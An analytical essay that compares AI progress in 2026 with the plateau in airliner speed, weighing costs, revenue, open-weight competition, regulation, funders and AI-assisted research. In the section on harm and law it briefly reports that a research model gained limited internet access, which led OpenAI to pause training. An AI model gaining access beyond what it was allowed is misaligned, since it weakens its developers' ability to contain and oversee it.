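Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, so T is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ 9, or 22%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting dates and for aircraft.

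| Trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI in 2026, counted from 2017 | 9 | 18% |
| AI in 2026, counted from 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| AI in 2026, counted from 2024 | 2 | 50% |
| Airliner cruise speed in 1960, counted from 1926 | 34 | 6% |
| Speed record in 1965, counted from 1909 | 56 | 3% |

The answer depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed, which was arguably 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that task lengths grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. The formula covers a change in either direction, so the 50% includes the chance that AI progress speeds up again.

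The rule would have given no warning of the airliner plateau. Applied in 1960, it would have given a 6% chance that airliner speed would level off within two years, when speed was already levelling off. This shows how little a forecaster can learn from the age of a trend, but it does not refute the rule. Events with a 6% chance do happen, and airliners are in the table only because their speed stopped rising. A forecaster in 1960 could have learned much more from the drag rise and the price of fuel.

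Even if progress levels off early, AI could by then be far more capable than it is now. Two more years of doubling every seven months would multiply the length of tasks AI can complete by about 11, from 12 hours to more than three working weeks.

### Choosing an analogy

Hobbs and colleagues also give the OECD's other three scenarios historical analogues. They use the discovery of antibiotics for slowing progress, Moore's law (the decades-long doubling of computing power on chips) for continued progress, and the falling cost of DNA sequencing for accelerating progress. These analogues help readers imagine the four futures, but they are not evidence about which is most likely, because Hobbs and colleagues chose each one to match its scenario's outcome.

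A little arithmetic shows why a hand-picked example proves so little. Suppose a writer can choose from 30 well-known technologies, each of which stalled or kept growing independently of the others. If each had only a one in ten chance of stalling, the chance that at least one did is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

A writer who searches many fast-growing technologies for one that plateaued, as airliner speed did, will almost certainly find one, whether each had a 10% or a 50% chance of plateauing. Finding one is therefore very weak evidence of how common plateaus are. A technology picked at random would be much better evidence, because it would be five times as likely to have plateaued if the chance were 50% than if it were 10%. To estimate how often fast growth stops, a researcher would have to choose technologies by a rule that ignores how they turned out, such as including every one whose main measure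 doubled each decade for 30 years.

The choice of measure creates the same problem within a single industry. Airliner speed stopped rising, but flying kept getting cheaper and safer, so an optimist about AI could just as easily cite aviation as an example of continued progress.

With AI, people may even disagree about whether a plateau has begun. Speed in miles per hour has a fixed meaning, but Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI ability has steps that always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that models needed much less improvement to go from three-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Doublings on METR's chart therefore do not all represent the same increase in difficulty.

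Even a single case like the airliner plateau can disprove a general claim. Airliner speed had risen for more than 30 years, and governments paid to develop supersonic airliners, some of which carried passengers, but typical cruise speed still stopped rising around 1960. Anyone who argues that AI must keep improving because it has improved quickly so far, or because developers already have the next system working, has to explain why the same reasoning failed for airliners.

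## The conditions that stopped airliner speed, and whether AI meets them in 2026

Aircraft stopped getting faster or bigger for several reasons, and physics was rarely the main one. The table lists the eight cases.

| Case | What was growing | What stopped it | Did it restart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller racers, 1934–1939 | Speed record | Physics (shock waves on the blades), and the end of race funding | Yes, with jets in 1945 |
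| Boeing 707, about 1960 | Airliner cruise speed | Cost (drag near Mach 1 raises fuel use) | Only on Concorde and the Tu-144 |
| XB-70 and SR-71, 1961–1976 | Speed of military aircraft | Loss of the sponsor, once missiles and satellites did the main jobs for less | Only in missiles and research aircraft |
| Boeing 2707, 1971 | Planned airliner speed | Loss of the sponsor, after doubts about cost and noise | No |
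| Concorde, 2003 | Airliner speed | Cost of a small fleet, and weak demand | No |
| Boeing 747 and Airbus A380, 2021 | Airliner size | Demand (airlines could not fill enough seats) | No |
| Boeing Sonic Cruiser, 2002 | Planned airliner speed | Demand (airlines preferred to save fuel) | No |
| Boom Overture, 2026 | Planned airliner speed | Undecided; the engine, money and noise rules are the main obstacles | It has not flown |

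The propeller came closest to a physical limit, and it is the only case where growth clearly restarted, because the jet engine avoided that limit. The economic limits have lasted much longer.

Five conditions recur in these cases: each gain cost more than the last, buyers valued each new gain less, a cheaper alternative did the job, the product harmed people who had not bought it, and a few sponsors could end the work by withdrawing. In 2026, AI meets some of these conditions, most of them only partly.

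### The cost of the next gain

The most advanced AI is getting much more expensive to develop and run. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. This spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Part of it goes to serving customers, so it overstates the cost of a new model, but training costs have also multiplied year after year.

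Anthropic has committed itself to spending far more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the share prospectus it amended in November lists $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the same money would build 23 of them. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If the computing bill keeps growing fourfold a year from its present annual rate of $40 billion, it will come to

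40 × (4 − 1) ÷ ln 4 ≈ $87 billion

over the next year. The commitments would therefore pay for most of another year of growth at the same pace.

The cost of any given level of AI ability is falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

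Some of this fall could come from investors subsidising customers, as a reader of the article suggested. But at Anthropic, at least, subsidy could explain very little of a 13-fold drop, because the company's operating loss was only about 3% of its revenue in the third quarter.

Prices across the whole market have fallen far more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices to a scale of ability based on benchmark scores. For models of equal ability, the price per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge) fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months of that period. Models differ in how many tokens they use to finish a job, and Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task. Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu measured something closer to the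 average price. Zhu's data cannot test Epoch AI's result, so both may be right.

Even a 13-fold fall in price would not rule out a plateau, because a falling price for a fixed level of performance does not show that performance is improving. Jets became cheaper to fly for decades while their speed stayed about the same.

AI developers can, however, turn cheaper computing into more ability. Bengio and colleagues describe inference-time scaling, in which a model uses extra computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science. If each step costs a thirteenth as much, a model can take 13 times as many for the same money, although later steps may add less than the first. Airlines had no comparable way to turn cheaper seats into speed.

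### What the next gain is worth

A rising bill need not stop a technology if buyers' spending rises as well. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. Its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but even the slower rate would multiply revenue by

1.47⁴ ≈ 4.7

in a year, slightly more than the fourfold growth in its computing bill. The industry had been speeding up before that. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

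Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a better model is worth, because it also rises when more people use an existing model. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure also grew faster than its revenue in the latest quarter. Revenue was 1.72 times that spending, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm for investors. Revenue rose by 47% over the three months, so those ratios imply that spending rose by 77%. Anthropic blames expensive short-term contracts, which it plans to replace with cheaper long-term ones. If spending still grows faster than revenue after that, the increase will look more like the rising costs that kept airliners below Mach 1.

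Many companies that use AI have yet to see much benefit. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. An AI developer's revenue can still multiply while the typical company sees no measurable gain, because a few thousand enthusiastic customers can produce that growth. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the past year, or about $2.2 million each, and around 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, at about $230 each.

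Concorde also had a small group of enthusiastic customers, who made one route profitable but could not support a second generation of aircraft. Anthropic's large customers already cover most of its costs, which Concorde's passengers never did if development costs are included.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. A passenger's journey has a similar limit, because a faster aircraft doesn't shorten the time on the ground. One of the paper's examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If a drug takes three years to find and seven to test, an AI that found it instantly would shorten the whole process by only 30%.

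Kapoor and colleagues expect models to improve quickly, and they want institutions to change so that more people benefit, for example by making drug testing faster. AI differs from air travel here, because an airline could do little about airport queues, while a company that buys AI can reorganise its own work, even if that takes years.

Current models also have much room to improve on ordinary work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six of them, including the two that led its own index of AI ability, on real tasks its staff had done. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This shortfall limits the value of current models, but it also means a better model could still add a great deal.

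### Cheaper models

Satellites took over most of the SR-71's work, and a slower, more economical airliner replaced the Sonic Cruiser. The nearest equivalents in AI are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition keeps prices low.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

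The lag has not shrunk steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

For many jobs, a few months' lag hardly matters. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a similar index and cost 60% as much. On tasks that take a person less than eight hours, either kind of model was good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has an interest in this result, but its estimate of the overall lag, about 4.4 months, is longer than Raschka's.

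Some customers have chosen the cheaper models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. It also reports that Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume developers were buying from OpenAI at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because the OpenAI figure is months older. Tokens from open models are also cheaper, so their share of tokens is larger than their share of spending.

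Anthropic's sales suggest that many customers still pay for the best models. In the quarter when Cloutier and colleagues described a breakthrough for open models, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, or 3.5% of what it earned. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, gives one reason open models may be less of a threat than they appear: the leading developers' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability.

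Cheaper substitutes for the best AI models keep catching up with them, whereas the subsonic jets that outsold Concorde never became supersonic. A customer who always picks a cheap AI model still gets a much better one each year. Epoch AI reports that even models that run on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the best, and it expects this small gap to push developers to keep improving their products.

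That pressure works only while developers can afford to respond to it. Boeing built the 747 for more than 50 years and could spread its development cost over that time. An AI developer has perhaps three to six months before a cheap rival matches its newest model, so it must earn back the cost quickly or rely on customers who need the best model available. If those customers became satisfied with older models, developers would have little reason to pay for the next one, and open models might soon have no better model to catch up with.

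### Harm to others and the law

A government can stop a product that buyers want if the product harms enough other people. The sonic boom was an unusually clear case because everyone under the flight path could hear it and the FAA could ban it with a simple speed limit.

AI's possible harms are more varied and harder to measure, and some could be far worse than broken sleep and rattling windows. These possible harms led OpenAI to pause some of its work in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including training frontier models without a live internet connection.

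OpenAI chose these pauses itself and ended them within weeks, while the American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted 53 years. The pauses are evidence that developers will accept short delays for safety, but they are weak evidence of what a government could impose.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both AI that far exceeds human ability and systems that show listed "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it.

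Such a ban would be harder to apply than the one on supersonic flight, because experts could argue for years about whether a model has a precursor trait, whereas an aircraft is either above Mach 1 or below it. An American law would also leave developers abroad free to continue, and the best open-weight model, which is Chinese, is only about three months behind. But the most advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centres, which a government could find easily.

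Congress also has less financial control over AI than it had over the Boeing 2707. It ended that project by refusing to fund it, but private companies pay for most frontier models, so Congress would have to ban the work to stop it.

### Who pays, and whether they could stop

Private investors have funded AI with sums that only governments used to risk on aircraft. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

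Anthropic depends less on investors than its reported losses suggest. It lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.2 billion, but $94 billion of the loss was an accounting charge on its financing agreements. Sacra puts the operating loss, which excludes that charge, at $1.26 billion. Revenue from customers was therefore already covering nearly all of the company's running costs.

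The greater risk is Anthropic's $895.4 billion of spending commitments, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate and six times its available funds. It can meet them only if revenue keeps growing for years or investors provide much more money.

Several of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, most of it dependent on milestones, while Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computing services within ten years. Microsoft and the AI chipmaker NVIDIA have also invested in Anthropic. If demand for AI disappointed, these companies could lose on both their Anthropic shares and their sales. They might then support Anthropic to protect their own business, or they might all cut back at once, as the foreign airlines did with Concorde after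 Pan American and TWA gave up their reservations.

AI's sponsors could also cut back quickly. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a deal that runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The Concorde treaty had no such clause, which helped keep the project going. AI has many more sponsors than supersonic aircraft had, so no single vote or minister could end it. But most of these sponsors have commercial motives and would probably leave sooner than a government if the returns disappeared.

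### AI that helps to build AI

AI models write code and run experiments for the companies that build their successors, so each improvement can speed up the next. If this effect is strong enough, it could offset rising costs. Aviation had no such offset, because a faster aircraft does not help engineers to design the next one.

METR sent staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 to assess how much the company's AI research and development had accelerated. They examined internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

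Estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up are very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

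*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers.

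By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to the news site Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its own successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

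The two companies may differ, or they may be measuring different things. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is consistent with Anthropic having gained more than its rivals. METR also considered that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a company's report on itself, but both cover only a short period.

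AI's help with research is also uneven. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with a clear test of success and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. A laboratory that automates its coding but still needs people to choose the questions faces much the same limit as the airline passenger. If a quarter of the work cannot be sped up, the whole project can go at most four times as fast.

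Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a simple extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it does depends on how much harder the research becomes. Suppose that a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and that it makes later research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation needs 1.3 times as much work, it will take

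12 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5 = 10.4 months.

If it needs 1.8 times as much work, it will take 14.4 months, and progress will slow despite the help. About a year of faster progress at one company cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

Faster research would not directly make organisations adopt AI sooner, and it could increase the pressure for legal limits. AP (2026) reported METR's findings under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. Cotra judged that the acceleration had already crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when AI's help doubles the pace of progress or the company expects it to. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

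### Many measures instead of one

AI has many abilities that can level off at different times, whereas an airliner's speed is a single number. Some measures of AI have almost reached their limits. According to Epoch AI, American adults could identify AI images about 71% of the time when they came from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of the time when they came from models released since 2025. Guessing would give 50%. Better image generators can hardly improve on that score, just as an airliner gains nothing from being able to fly much further than halfway round the Earth. In open-ended research, by contrast, most of the improvement is still to come.

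When researchers combine many benchmarks into one index, the measured speed of progress depends on which benchmarks they include. Zhu tested this by removing six that showed signs of contamination, meaning that models might have seen the answers during training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders. But under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, the contribution of rising ability to the fall in prices shrank to about half. Researchers using different benchmarks could therefore agree on which models are better but disagree by a factor of two about how fast models are improving.
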